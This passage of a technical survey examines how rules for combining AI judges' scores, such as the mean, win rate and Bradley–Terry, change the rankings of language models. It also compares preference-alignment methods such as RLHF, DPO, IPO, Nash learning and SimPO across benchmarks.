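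Counting wins helps here because only the small differences are informative. The opposite may be true of Mixtral on Arena-Hard's prompts, where the mean did much better. If a judge's one-point differences are mostly noise and its rare low scores identify real failures, the mean should give the better ranking.

### Which rule suits which judge

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) ran a much larger test with 48 judges. Eight were reward models, which are trained to score answers. The other 40 were ten language models, each used in four ways. The judges produced 1.5 million scores for 63 systems' answers to Arena-Hard's 500 prompts. The paper combined the scores by mean, median, win rate and Bradley–Terry, and compared the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena's, which covered 59 of the systems.

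The published results show a clear pattern if we count, for each judge, whether Bradley–Terry or the mean came closer to the human ranking.

| What the judge gives | Bradley–Terry closer | Mean closer |
|---|---|---|
| A score from 0 to 100 | **8** | 2 |
| One of five words, from "very bad" to "very good" | **8** | 2 |
| A five-label comparison with an anchor's answer | 1 | **9** |
| The probability that the answer is good | 5 | 5 |
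| A reward model's score | 1 | **7** |

When language models gave scores from 0 to 100, Bradley–Terry's average advantage on Kendall's correlation was about 0.03, or roughly 27 of the 1,711 pairs of systems. These judges tended to reuse the same few numbers, and the distances between those numbers may mean little.

Reward models suited the mean better, probably because developers usually train them so that the gap between two scores reflects how strongly people prefer one answer. A comparison with an anchor also records the strength of a preference, but turning the scores into wins discards it.

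The largest gap came when Mistral Large gave the probability that an answer was good. The mean reached 0.73 and Bradley–Terry only 0.37. Judges used this way usually gave probabilities very close to 0 or 1, so many wins depended on tiny differences. Llama's scores on AlpacaEval were also bunched together, but this time counting wins made the ranking worse. An evaluator therefore needs to know whether a judge's small differences are informative, and can find out by comparing a sample of them with human verdicts.

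Gera and colleagues found that the rule had no statistically significant effect on how well the language-model judges ranked systems. It accounted for 2% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. The same measure was 81% for the choice of model and 51% for how the model gave its verdicts. This is good evidence that the choice of judge matters more than the choice of rule. But the rule's average effect is small partly because its effects on different judges cancel out. Among the 40 language-model judges, Bradley–Terry was closer for 22 and the mean for 18.

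Two rules can also have similar correlations with the human ranking and put different systems first. For example, each might disagree with the human ranking on a different 10% of pairs.

### Evidence that the rule hardly matters

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, studied language models that decide which homeless households or emergency patients should have priority. To check whether the aggregation rule mattered, they simulated judges that compared every pair of 50 items, then ranked the items by Bradley–Terry, Borda count and Rank Centrality. Rank Centrality ranks items by how often someone would visit each one if they kept moving from an item to one that beat it.

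All three rules recovered the true order with nearly identical accuracy, and their rankings were about equally stable across repeated runs. Accuracy depended mainly on the quality of the comparisons, which the researchers measured by how few groups of three items formed a cycle.

Bradley–Terry and Borda were bound to produce the same order, because every pair met equally often. The simulated verdicts also came from a Bradley–Terry model, in which cycles become rare as the number of items grows. When the researchers used real language models, the share of groups forming a cycle stayed about the same as they added more cases. The simulation is still useful evidence that switching between pairwise rules gains little once a judge has compared every pair. It had no scores to average, so it can't show whether ranking by mean score would have given the same order.

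Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, did include the mean. They ranked 20 models by average accuracy and compared that ranking with those from 71 other methods. Each model attempted every question 80 times, across four mathematics competitions of 30 questions each.

| Competition | Average Kendall correlation with the accuracy ranking | Lowest | Methods with exactly the same order |
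|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 20 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 19 |
| HMMT 2025 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 34 |
| BrUMO 2025 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 26 |

The lowest correlations came from a few voting rules and from methods that give harder questions more weight.

This looks like strong evidence that the rule is unimportant, but the type of score explains much of it. Each attempt is either right or wrong, so one model can beat another on a question only by one point. Adding up over all attempts,

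wins − losses = the first model's correct answers − the second model's correct answers.

When answers are marked right or wrong and ties count as half a win, a model with more correct answers beats every less accurate model head-to-head. The mean, Borda, Copeland and Kemeny must then rank the models in the same order, and so must Bradley–Terry if every pair of models is compared equally often. With judges' scores from 1 to 10, these methods can produce different orders because some wins are by larger margins than others.

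The study also shows that chance can change a ranking more than the choice of method does. When Hariri and colleagues ranked the models on HMMT by average accuracy from a single attempt per question, the ranking had a correlation of only 0.79 with the one based on all 80 attempts. That corresponds to about 20 of the 190 pairs of models being in a different order, compared with about five for a typical change of method. An evaluator with one attempt per question would gain more from extra attempts than from a better rule.

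A stable method isn't necessarily a good one. With the four competitions pooled, a version of Nanson's voting rule had the closest match between rankings based on one attempt and rankings based on all 80, at 0.89. But its single-attempt rankings had a correlation of 0.81 with the accuracy ranking, compared with 0.87 for simple averaging.

### Can preferences recover accuracy?

In *Correct Looks Better* (ICML 2026), Remeli and Hardt tested whether Bradley–Terry rankings from AI judges match rankings by accuracy. They ranked between 10 and 27 models on five benchmarks with known answers, including the science test GPQA Diamond and the fact-recall test SimpleQA. Five judges chose between pairs of answers without seeing the benchmark's correct answer.

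Kendall's correlation with the accuracy ranking was above 0.79. On four of the five benchmarks, only 6–9% of model pairs were in the wrong order.

Ranking models by wins can give nearly the same order as ranking them by correct answers, even though both answers were right or both were wrong in 60% of the comparisons. Judges often relied on superficial features in those cases, but rankings from those cases alone still had a correlation of 0.68 with the accuracy ranking, so models that answered more questions correctly also tended to write answers that looked better. This result doesn't isolate the effect of the aggregation rule, because the accuracy ranking uses an answer key and the ranking by wins uses a judge's preferences.

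Remeli and Hardt also had judges grade single answers as correct or incorrect. With a strong judge, single grades and comparisons gave similar rankings. With a weak judge on SimpleQA, single grades put 38% of pairs in the wrong order and comparisons put 20%. This matches Gao and colleagues' finding that comparisons help weak judges most, although Remeli and Hardt changed the kind of verdict as well as the arithmetic.

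### What makes the rules disagree

Most disagreements between ways of combining scores occur when the systems are close. The mean and median of any set of score differences are at most one standard deviation apart, so adding scores and counting wins can favour different systems only when the average lead is smaller than one standard deviation, as most real leads are. If the differences follow a bell curve, a system that leads by one standard deviation wins 84% of the time.

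If we assume the score differences between two systems follow a bell curve, we can calculate how often chance alone makes the two rules disagree in an evaluation with 500 prompts.

| True win rate of the better system | Chance that the mean and the win count favour different systems |
|---|---|
| 50% (no real difference) | 21% |
| 54% | 3% |
| 58% | Less than 0.1% |

The two rules are even more likely to choose different winners when several systems at the top are nearly equal. Judges are also less reliable when systems are close in quality. Gao and colleagues found that, with GPT-4o judging AlpacaEval's prompts, Kendall's correlation with the human ranking fell by 0.25 when they kept only pairs within about 40 Arena rating points of each other.

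Skewed score differences, such as many narrow wins and a few heavy losses, produce disagreements between the rules that more prompts can't remove. A larger sample only makes it clearer that the rules rank different systems first. This is probably why the disagreement in Peyrard and colleagues' data levelled off instead of falling to zero.

Rules that usually agree differ more under **sparse schedules**, where only some pairs are compared. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Liusie and colleagues in which win ratios and Bradley–Terry performed almost identically when every pair was compared. When only some pairs were compared, Bradley–Terry did slightly but consistently better across several AI judges. The gain can be much larger if some systems face only weak opponents, as in the earlier example of a system that won 90%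 of its games.

Missing comparisons also make the rankings from any one rule less stable. Pokharel and colleagues simulated 30 items and ranked them twice, each time from a random 20% of the pairs. The two rankings correlated at only about 0.55, although the simulated judge was equally consistent throughout. When an evaluator can't run every comparison, Gao and colleagues recommend using more prompts with fewer comparisons on each.

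Win counts magnify judge noise in small score differences, while means magnify it in large ones. Neither rule can correct a judge that consistently favours a particular system. For example, most of the judges in *JuStRank* overrated Athene-70B, and many ranked it first.

### First place and the rest of the list

A high correlation between two rankings is compatible with a change of winner, because Kendall's correlation gives every pair of systems the same weight:

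correlation = 1 − 2 × share of pairs in opposite orders.

With 20 systems there are 190 pairs.

| Change in the ranking | Pairs reversed | Correlation | New winner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top two swap places | 1 | 0.989 | Yes |
| The fifth system moves to first | 4 | 0.958 | Yes |
| The bottom ten reverse their order | 45 | 0.526 | No |

In Hariri and colleagues' study, the median correlation on two of the competitions was 0.989, which is the value for one reversed pair. We can't tell from the correlation alone whether that pair was at the top of the ranking.

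Peyrard and colleagues' two results are consistent. Their evaluations had about 250 pairs of systems on average, so a 9% disagreement means around 22 reversed pairs. A single reversed pair is enough to change the winner if it includes the leading system.

A correlation of 0.95 may reassure a company choosing among many models, since a model near the top under one rule is likely to be near the top under another. It is much weaker support for a claim that one system is the best. Changing the rule is most likely to overturn such a claim when the lead is small, which is also when deleting a handful of votes can overturn it.

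## Comparisons of alignment methods

Each alignment method combines thousands of training preferences into a policy. To compare the methods, researchers then combine a judge's verdicts into one score per method. A method may score well partly because its own aggregation rule resembles the one used in the test.

### What each method maximises

RLHF maximises the average reward of the policy's answers, minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the objective as

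E[r(x, y)] − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the policy in training, π₀ is the starting model, and λ sets the size of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they move apart. The best policy under this objective is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

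where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

DPO has the same ideal solution. It solves the last equation for the reward and puts the result into the Bradley–Terry model, where Z(x) cancels. For a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, write

m = log[π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − log[π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)].

DPO's loss is log(1 + e^(−λm)), so training can lower it by making the preferred answer more likely, relative to the starting model, than the rejected one.

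The ideal objective of identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the average reward with the average probability that a judge prefers the policy's answer to one from the model that supplied the training comparisons. Under Bradley–Terry, RLHF averages the log-odds of that preference instead. The two objectives differ most when judges nearly always agree. Raising a preference from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds but less than one percentage point to the probability. IPO's practical loss, (m − 1/(2τ))², also stops pushing two answers apart once m reaches 1/(2τ), whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as m grows.

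Nash learning from human feedback has no fixed opponent. It looks for the policy that does best against whichever opponent is hardest for it:

max over π of min over π′ of P(judge prefers π's answer to π′'s answer).

Real training runs may end far from these ideal solutions. Zhang and Ranganath prove that a lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher win rate. They also find that RLHF, Nash learning and other methods that directly optimise a form of win rate do worse than theory suggests, because their objectives are hard to optimise. Optimisation success predicted performance better than the choice of objective did. So the training rule may matter less in practice than in the following examples.

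### Two good policies and two tests

Suppose a test has two prompts, and the starting model is equally likely to write a good or a bad answer to each. Bad answers score 0, while the good answer scores 6 on the first prompt and 1 on the second. One policy maximises average reward with λ = 2, and another maximises its win rate against the starting model with the same total drift.

| | Reward maximiser | Win-rate maximiser |
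|---|---|---|
| Good answers on prompt 1 | 95% | 85% |
| Good answers on prompt 2 | 62% | 85% |
| Mean score | **3.17** | 2.97 |
| Win rate, with ties as half | 64% | **67%** |

The reward maximiser uses most of its permitted drift on the first prompt, where a good answer earns more reward. The win-rate maximiser divides its drift equally between the two prompts, because a win counts the same on both. Each policy is the best possible under its own rule, so which method looks better depends on which rule the evaluator uses.

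This example assumes that RLHF uses the true rewards. If it instead learned them from a judge who always picks the good answer, a Bradley–Terry fit would put an infinite reward gap between the answers on both prompts, and the sixfold difference in value would disappear. The conflict would also disappear if the policies could drift without limit, since both would always give the good answer.

### Best-of-n sampling

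Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the starting model, without training it further, and keeps the one with the highest reward. We can calculate its win rate by giving each answer a percentile, the share of the starting model's answers that score below it.

1. If scores never tie, the percentile of a random answer is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.
2. All n answers fall below a percentile u with probability uⁿ, so the average percentile of the best one is n/(n + 1).
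3. An answer at percentile u beats a fresh answer from the starting model with probability u. The win rate is therefore n/(n + 1).

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the win rate can't exceed this value. It also shows that the drift is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which earlier papers had treated as its exact value.

| n | Win rate without ties | Upper limit on drift |
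|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 3.62 |

Ties lower the win rate of best-of-n against the starting model. If the starting model can write only two answers and writes each equally often, best-of-4 wins 72% of the time, counting a tie as half a win, and best-of-n can't exceed 75% for any n.

Best-of-n chooses an answer using only the order of the rewards, so it is well suited to a test by win rate. With no ties, best-of-4 wins 80% of the time, and the highest win rate any policy could achieve with the same drift is 80.4%. Both figures assume that the judge in the test ranks answers in the same order as the reward used to select them. RLHF's ideal solution instead has the highest average reward for its drift. Beirami and colleagues cite experiments in which best-of-n achieved a better trade-off between win rate and drift than reinforcement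 learning did. Part of that advantage may come from measuring wins instead of average reward.

### How reward learning combines annotators

The people who supply training preferences often want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what a single reward model learns from their combined preferences. It proves that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by Borda count if data is unlimited, the pairs of answers compared are chosen uniformly, and the reward model can give each answer any value. A Bradley–Terry fit to a balanced schedule ranks systems in the same way.

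In the earlier five-vote case, two annotators rank three answers A, B, C and three rank them C, A, B. Suppose the starting model gives each answer a third of the time. A has the highest Borda count, so RLHF or DPO with a negligible drift penalty would always answer A. Nash learning would choose C, the Condorcet winner.

| Training method | Answer | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against the other method |
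|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF or DPO | A | **63%** | 40% |
| Nash learning | C | 57% | **60%** |

An evaluator who compares each method with the starting model would rank RLHF first, while one who compares the two methods directly would rank Nash learning first.

Neither result depends on how strongly the annotators feel. If the three who prefer C value it at 10, A at 1 and B at 0, and the other two value A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0, then C has the highest average value, at 6 compared with 1.4 for A. Reward learning would still choose A, although both the majority and the average favour C. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist.

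The main example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college.

| | 80% of users | 20% of users | Mean score | Share who prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer that mentions the grant | 5 | 9 | **5.8** | 20% |
| Answer that leaves it out | 6 | 2 | 5.2 | **80%** |

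A method that learned to predict users' scores would mention the grant, and a method that learned from their choices would leave it out. Each would win a test that used the same measure, scores or choices, that it learned from.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also explain reward learning through the Borda count, which is the average, over annotators, of an answer's percentile among all the answers as that annotator values them. A very strong preference therefore adds no more than a mild one that moves the answer up the same number of places. This can disadvantage a minority with a great deal at stake, as in the Pell Grant case, but it also limits the influence of people with extreme tastes. The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value when annotators' disagreement varies in the same way for every answer and its distribution meets mild conditions.

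They also tested a different rule on a real dataset that mixes judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. Their model predicts a distribution of possible rewards for each reply instead of a single reward, and the distribution is wide when the two criteria conflict. They gave it pairs of replies to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm. One version of the model preferred the harmful reply in 32.1% of cases. When they ranked replies by the 1st percentile of each distribution, that figure fell to 13.4%, and accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions stayed at 66.2%. The trained model was the same both times, so the improvement came entirely from the rule. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply in 25.1% of cases and was slightly more accurate, at 68.2%.

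### Unanimous preferences that training reverses

The Borda result assumes that the reward model can give every answer any value, but a real reward model has to generalise from features of an answer. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest kind, which scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features. They prove that fitting the weights by Bradley–Terry can violate Pareto optimality, the requirement to respect unanimous preferences. It can also violate pairwise majority consistency, which requires the learned reward to match the majority's ranking whenever the majority verdicts form a ranking that some set of weights can produce.

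Four answers with two features are enough to make both fail. Suppose three annotators weight the features 1 and 4, and a fourth weights them −1 and −1. We fit one pair of weights to their choices on all six pairs of answers.

| Answer | Features | Value to three annotators | Value to the fourth | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50, 50 | 250 | −100 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 0, 50 | 200 | −50 | 0.87 |
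| 3 | −3, 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

All four annotators prefer answer 3 to answer 4, but the fitted reward puts answer 4 ahead. Weights of 1 and 4 would exactly reproduce the majority's ranking of 1, 2, 3, 4. The fit reverses answers 3 and 4 because their features are nearly identical, so the error adds very little to the loss. The annotators' split on the other pairs mainly determines the weights.

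The mistake in this example is tiny, and the theorem doesn't show how often larger ones occur. It applies to a wide range of losses, though, including Bradley–Terry and hinge loss. Ge and colleagues propose a voting-based rule that meets both requirements when each annotator's ranking can be produced by a linear reward.

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, report that Hollender and Kraiczy extended the failures to polynomial rewards of limited degree, so richer rewards don't necessarily solve the problem. Collecting comparisons evenly in all directions restores Pareto optimality but not majority consistency. Nasipuri and colleagues also point out an incorrect value in Ge and colleagues' proof, which can be fixed without changing the result. Their training method penalises each majority or unanimous preference that the linear reward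 gets wrong, and it produced 16% fewer violations than a Bradley–Terry fit on one dataset of real annotators.

### How much average value a method can lose

Even a method that meets both requirements could leave users badly off on average. The general lower limit on distortion described earlier grows like β/2 when β, the reliability of users' choices, is large. Gölz and colleagues also compare particular methods.

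| Method | No limit on drift | Limited drift |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about β | Can grow exponentially with β |

Nash learning has the best possible guarantee, which holds for any population of users, any starting model and any way of choosing which answers to compare. RLHF's distortion with limited drift has no upper bound if the two answers in a comparison are not drawn independently.

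These are worst cases, so they don't show that Nash learning would satisfy real users better. Standard benchmarks wouldn't resolve this either, because they typically use one AI judge in place of people with different tastes.

### The comparisons in SimPO

*SimPO* (2024) introduced a variant of DPO and compared it with eight other methods on three benchmarks. SimPO scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, requires the preferred answer to outscore the other by a set margin, and doesn't use the starting model during this stage of training. Of the other methods, KTO learns from answers labelled good or bad, and R-DPO adds a length penalty to DPO. CPO, ORPO, RRHF and SLiC-HF combine preference learning with ordinary training on the preferred answers. CPO here is contrastive preference optimisation, which is unrelated to the 2026 method with the same initials.

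The benchmarks combine verdicts in different ways. MT-Bench has 80 questions, and a judge scores each answer on its own from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts and reports both a win rate against an anchor and a length-controlled win rate. Arena-Hard also reports a win rate against an anchor. The table gives the results for policies trained from Mistral 7B Instruct. Ranks are in brackets, and the MT-Bench judge is GPT-4.

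| Method | MT-Bench mean | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 7.6 (5=) | **34.8% (1)** | **32.1% (1)** | 21.0% (2) |
| R-DPO | 7.5 (8=) | 24.5% (7) | 27.3% (2) | 16.1% (9) |
| DPO | 7.6 (5=) | 24.9% (3=) | 26.8% (3) | 16.3% (7) |
| RRHF | 7.6 (5=) | 24.8% (5) | 25.3% (4) | 18.1% (5) |
| KTO | 7.7 (3=) | 23.6% (8) | 24.5% (5=) | 17.9% (6) |
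| ORPO | 7.7 (3=) | 24.9% (3=) | 24.5% (5=) | 20.8% (3) |
| SLiC-HF | **7.8 (1=)** | 24.6% (6) | 24.1% (7) | 18.9% (4) |
| CPO | 7.5 (8=) | 28.8% (2) | 23.8% (8) | **22.6% (1)** |
| IPO | **7.8 (1=)** | 20.3% (9) | 20.3% (9) | 16.2% (8) |

Every method changes rank at least once. IPO is joint first by mean score but last by both AlpacaEval win rates, although its ideal objective is a probability of winning. If the match between training rule and test rule decided these results, we would expect IPO to rank higher by win rate than by mean score.

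The winner also depends on the benchmark for the other three starting models.

| Starting model | MT-Bench, GPT-4 as judge | AlpacaEval, both versions | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | SLiC-HF and R-DPO | SimPO | SimPO |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | SLiC-HF and IPO | SimPO | CPO |
| Llama 3 8B Base | KTO | SimPO | SimPO |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | IPO | SimPO | SimPO |

Changing the MT-Bench judge changed which method came first, even though scores were still averaged. With GPT-4 Turbo in place of GPT-4, SimPO had the highest or joint highest mean score for all four starting models. The results therefore don't establish that averaging scores favours other methods and counting wins favours SimPO.

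The prompts and the anchor could explain some of the remaining differences. AlpacaEval's anchor, GPT-4 Turbo, beat each of these policies on more than half of the prompts, so the win rate mostly counts a policy's best replies, whereas MT-Bench's mean also reflects its ordinary ones. Chance also matters, because the MT-Bench means in the first table span only 0.3 points on 80 questions, and *SimPO* attributes small differences on that benchmark to randomness.

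Only the raw and length-controlled win rate columns differ solely in the aggregation rule, because both use the same verdicts on the same answers.

### Length control

AI judges tend to prefer longer answers. AlpacaEval corrects for this with a logistic regression, much like Arena's style adjustment. For each method, the regression predicts the log-odds that the judge prefers its answer to the anchor's:

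log-odds = quality of the method + effect of the length difference + effect of the prompt's difficulty.

The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted chance of winning with the length term set to zero. For example, suppose the quality term is −0.2 on a typical prompt and the method's longer answers add 0.6. The judge then prefers the method 60% of the time, but the method's length-controlled win rate is 45%. If a method's answers are shorter than the anchor's, length control usually raises its win rate.

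In the table for Mistral 7B Instruct, length control moves CPO from second place to eighth and R-DPO from seventh to second. These changes fit the fact that R-DPO penalises length in training, while CPO's answers were on average 50% longer than SimPO's. CPO also fell from fifth to seventh on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Across all four starting models, length control reversed the order of 20 of the 144 pairs of methods, eight of which included CPO, but it never changed which method came first.

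Length may also explain much of the disagreement between AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which had no length control in these tests. For Mistral 7B Instruct, Arena-Hard ordered 20 of the 36 pairs differently from AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, but only seven differently from its raw win rate. The gap was smaller for the other starting models, and across all four, 38 pairs differed from the length-controlled order and 23 from the raw order. *SimPO* suggests that CPO leads on Arena-Hard because its answers are longer. As with Arena's style adjustment, CPO's lower rank under length control is fair only if the extra length wasn't useful.

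### Later tests of the same methods

In *ConfPO*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) evaluated the trained models that SimPO's developers had released, using a different AlpacaEval judge set-up that agrees more closely with human verdicts. They also retrained SimPO themselves and added their own method, ConfPO, which learns only from the tokens that the policy finds relatively unlikely. These are some of their results for Mistral 7B Instruct, with ranks out of ten methods.

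| Method | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfPO | **38.4% (1)** | **39.1% (1)** | 22.4% (2) |
| CPO | 38.0% (2) | 29.8% (9) | **22.6% (1)** |
| SimPO | 37.3% (3) | 37.0% (2) | 21.0% (3) |
| DPO | 31.9% (6) | 36.1% (3) | 16.3% (8) |
| KTO | 29.8% (8) | 32.9% (6) | 17.9% (7) |
| IPO | 26.8% (10) | 28.4% (10) | 16.2% (9) |

Without the new method, CPO would have come first by raw win rate and SimPO first by length-controlled win rate, so the aggregation rule alone changes the winner. CPO's raw lead over SimPO is only 0.7 points on 805 prompts, which could easily be chance. Its 7.2-point deficit after length control is much less likely to be chance.

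For Llama 3 8B Base, the order of DPO and IPO depends on the scoring rule. IPO leads by 25.5% to 23.9% on raw win rate, but DPO leads by 25.4% to 22.5% after length control. In *SimPO*, DPO led IPO on both measures, so the judge's set-up also affects their order.

The two papers let us compare the effect of length control with that of the judge's set-up. Apart from SimPO, which Yoon and colleagues retrained, the papers share eight methods and four starting models, which gives 112 pairs of methods with the same starting model.

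| What changed | Pairs in the opposite order |
|---|---|
| Length control added, original set-up | 20 |
| Length control added, new set-up | 26 |
| New set-up, raw win rates | 25 |

Changing how the judge compared answers therefore reordered the methods about as much as adjusting for length did.

In *AlphaPO*, Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared their method, which changes the shape of SimPO's reward, with versions of DPO and SimPO that they trained themselves. For Gemma 2 9B Instruct, AlphaPO had the highest length-controlled win rate, but SimPO had a slightly higher raw win rate on the same verdicts.

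The results for Llama 3 8B Instruct are harder to interpret because the rows differ in the reward model that chose the preferred and rejected training answers.

| Reward model | Method | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM | DPO | 36.84% | 39.18% | **34.1%** |
| PairRM | SimPO | **36.90%** | **42.05%** | 32.8% |
| ArmoRM | DPO | 45.61% | 47.19% | **35.5%** |
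| ArmoRM | SimPO | **46.54%** | **51.66%** | 35.4% |

SimPO leads on AlpacaEval and DPO leads on Arena-Hard, so the reversal could come from the prompts, the anchor, length or differences between training runs. *SimPO* used the same starting model and PairRM, and reported SimPO ahead of DPO on Arena-Hard by 33.8% to 32.6%.

*SimPER* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for the older methods that are identical to those in *SimPO*, so only the row for its new method, SimPER, adds evidence. SimPER had the highest AlpacaEval win rates for all four starting models, with and without length control. On mean MT-Bench score, it tied for second with DPO and SimPO on Llama 3 8B Base (7.7, behind KTO's 7.8) and came second on Llama 3 8B Instruct (8.2, behind IPO's 8.3).

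### Choosing settings by the test's own rule

The scoring rule can also affect which version of each method enters the final comparison, because developers usually train several versions with different settings and keep the best. Gupta and colleagues describe how SimPO's developers tuned its settings for benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2 and used the win rate to select the final model. As the developers raised the margin by which preferred answers had to beat rejected ones, accuracy on held-out pairs of answers kept improving, but the AlpacaEval win rate rose and then fell. Choosing by accuracy would therefore have favoured a larger margin than choosing by win rate.

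Tuning every method on one rule could inflate its results under that rule and make its results under others look worse than necessary. A fairer way to compare rules would be to tune each method separately for mean score and for win rate, using prompts that don't appear in the final test, and report both versions under both rules.
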